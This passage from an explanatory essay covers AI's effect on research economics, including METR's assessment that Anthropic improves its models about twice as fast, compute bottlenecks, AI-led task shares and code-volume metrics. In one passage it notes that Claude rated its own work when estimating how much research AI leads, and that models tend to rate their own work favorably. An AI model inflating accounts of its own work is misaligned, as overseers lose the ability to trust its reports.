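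The supply of problems can also grow as people turn messy needs into tasks that AI can attempt, but they have to pay for specifying the job, supplying the data and checking the result. Suppose AI succeeds at 80% of tasks worth 1 each, so a prepared task is worth 0.80 on average. If preparing it costs 0.30, the remaining 0.50 can pay for computing power, and entrepreneurs will keep preparing new tasks until computing power is scarce again. If preparing it costs 0.90, nobody prepares new tasks, AI runs out of existing ones, and people with less knowledge lose out.

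This fits the history of the Erdős problems well. Mathematicians had prepared hundreds of problems and published them for free. When OpenAI had enough computing power to try 4,000 open problems at once, amateurs had little left to contribute.

Garicano's argument is more encouraging for the structural engineer, who knows of a real need that nobody has turned into a task. But it assumes that anyone can prepare new tasks at the same constant cost. If a task requires private data or a laboratory, only the owner of the data or laboratory can prepare it, and the owner will keep most of the profit. Garicano also shows only that wages stay above zero, so they could still be very low.

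### Acceleration at Anthropic

AI companies are a good place to test these ideas, because they use the strongest models to do research on AI. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, where they studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Their report is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They mainly used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) collects the main figures:

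| Estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR) |

METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later speed-up, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

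METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw "signs of life".

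Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, because publishing it could help competitors. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it needs the company's cooperation for future access. Lorica notes that METR's access to internal systems and unreleased models was limited. The benchmarks also cover well-specified tasks, so a doubling in scores may not mean a doubling in useful abilities. Some researchers had expected a much smaller speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

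Doubling progress requires much more than doubling researchers' speed, as Cotra (2026) explains step by step in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

1. A model's capability depends on both its training compute and its algorithms. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
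2. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also need compute. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Keeping up the new pace therefore takes more labour every month, and Cotra's estimate for today is about ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate that internal models give them a twelvefold increase, close to Cotra's figure, but the METR trials found that people often overestimate how much AI helps them. Ten times the labour here means that AI helps as much as if every employee did everything ten times faster, including meetings, rather than as much as having ten times the staff. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this "serial labor acceleration" and considered even a fourfold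 increase very unlikely for an earlier Anthropic model.

AI research is a special case in the idea production function because new ideas lead to better models, which then add to research effort. Progress could keep accelerating if each improvement adds more effort than the next one requires. Cotra thinks the acceleration could compound very quickly. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

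### Compute as the bottleneck

Experiments in AI research run on computers, so compute plays the same part as the test foundations. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to:

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If compute stays the same, doubling progress takes 3.5 times the labour. But a company whose researchers get more done has a strong incentive to buy them more compute. If labour and compute both double, progress also doubles, and labour accounts for only 55% of the increase. Applying that share to METR's 80% would attribute 44% of the acceleration to AI labour. Tadepalli also puts AI's share below half.

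Tadepalli's objection is reasonable because it concerns the compute that researchers use for experiments, whereas METR ruled out faster growth in training compute. Its strength depends on how much Anthropic scaled up its experiments. If Anthropic bought more compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI still indirectly caused that part of the acceleration.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) nevertheless attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, less than outsiders had typically estimated.

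The two claims are compatible if finding better algorithms takes many experiments. Denain and Wu studied AI developers' spending for Epoch AI after the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai went public. They describe the final training run as the last step in a long process, in which companies first use compute to test ideas at different scales, generate training data and train models that they never release.

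### Work that AI leads, and code that it writes

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* rates AI's involvement in the company's own AI research and development on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from none to full autonomy. By this measure, Claude "led" 26% of that work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work and was fully autonomous in none of it.

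According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI did the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude decided which level of automation applied.

The share of tasks led by AI rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. That rise is too large to come entirely from the measurement method, but the level is uncertain because Claude was rating its own work, which models tend to rate favorably. The share of tasks AI leads is also different from the share of value it adds. If AI led a quarter of the work but people still chose every research direction, the company could depend on its best researchers as much as before.

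Counts of code are even less reliable as a measure of research. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per person per day as in 2021 to 2024. METR (2026) published one researcher's estimate of what this means for research output. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and the rest of their work is no faster, then under a Cobb-Douglas function eight times the code is equivalent to √8, or about 2.8, times the research labour. By Greenblatt's formula, that would mean 1.8 times the progress if compute stays the same.

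AI also writes longer code for the same job. In METR's first trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, although only ten developers provided usable data and the interval ran from 1.2 to 2.6. Correcting for this lowers every figure:

| | At face value | If AI code is 1.8 times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Code per person | 8 times | 4.4 times |
| Research labour | 2.8 times | 2.1 times |
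| Software progress | 1.8 times | 1.5 times |

Even the lower figures hold only if the extra code is useful. The METR analysis mentions that researchers may write code that adds nothing to their research, partly because working with agents is fun. Redwood Research similarly says that AI lets people "cheaply generate lots of very low value code". A script that nobody needed counts as much towards the eightfold figure as a new training method does.

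Cotra's tenfold estimate is much higher than 2.8, but both figures could be right for their dates, because the models have improved since the spring and Cotra counts help with everything researchers do. Still, with estimates this far apart, people outside the company can say little more than that AI has made its researchers considerably faster.

### Newcomers and established firms

Cheap desk work lowers the cost of starting a research project for almost everyone, but it doesn't help everyone equally. It helps most when a shortage of expert time was what held an organisation back. Suppose that AI now does the desk work on the foundation project for $6,000, whoever buys it:

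| Organisation | Desk work before | Tests | Total before | Total with AI | Projects for the same budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large firm with its own laboratory | $60,000 | $40,000 | $100,000 | $46,000 | 2.2 times |
| Start-up that has to rent a laboratory | $60,000 | $80,000 | $140,000 | $86,000 | 1.6 times |
| Start-up that has to hire expensive consultants | $120,000 | $40,000 | $160,000 | $46,000 | 3.5 times |
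| University that pays low salaries | $15,000 | $40,000 | $55,000 | $46,000 | 1.2 times |

The start-up that needed consultants catches up completely with the large firm, as long as it has someone who can tell good work from bad. The start-up without a laboratory also saves money, but its projects now cost 1.9 times as much as the large firm's, up from 1.4 times.

If the university, which might be in a poorer country, could already hire every specialist it needed, it gains least and loses its old advantage of cheap researchers. But if nobody nearby could do the calculations, AI makes the project possible, which is worth far more than a 16% saving.

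The preprint study by Kusumegi and colleagues offers some evidence for that kind of gain. It suggests that AI helped researchers at Asian institutions most, probably by removing the barrier of writing in English, but it counted papers rather than discoveries.

Other evidence is less encouraging for newcomers. Chen and Stratton found that slow reviews held back some of the gains from coding agents. A large firm can move senior staff into reviewing, but a start-up may have no senior staff. Amateurs did well in mathematics in early 2026, until companies with more compute and unreleased models overtook them. Mathematics should have been the easiest field to enter, since it has no laboratory costs.

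Both forces affect AI development itself. Epoch AI identifies three ways for laboratories with little compute to keep up: improve algorithms and data faster than rivals with more compute, copy those rivals' innovations, or train on the output of their models. Only the first could put them ahead. The rivals can use the same methods, so each method closes the gap only if it helps the laboratories with less compute more.

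Copying may well help poorer companies more. If most development compute goes to finding out what works, a competitor that learns the answer can skip much of that compute. This probably helps explain why developers of open-weight models are only months behind the leading companies. It also gives those companies a strong reason for secrecy. Anthropic redacted its estimates of algorithmic progress, among other things. The idea production function assumes that everyone draws on the same stock of ideas, but a company that keeps its best ideas to itself draws on a larger stock than anyone else.

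Some discoveries may also be out of reach for small laboratories. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that some improvements barely help small models but greatly help large ones. In a hypothetical example, a technique makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient, but it makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A university that tried the technique on a small model would reasonably conclude that it was hardly worth using.

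Leading AI companies don't yet use most of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, but their share may grow much larger within a few years. Outsiders would then compete for the rest, which could make their own experiments more expensive. Mowshowitz quotes a loose guess by the forecaster Peter Wildeford that AI companies already run their models with about 10,000 times as much compute as members of the public do. Even with equal access to a model, outsiders would get far fewer attempts at each problem than the company.

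Private data could favour either small firms or large ones. The structural engineer's firm has records of its own foundations that no AI company can buy access to, so it can study a question that others can't. But a large contractor may have measured hundreds of foundations on every type of soil, and AI makes those records cheaper to analyse too.
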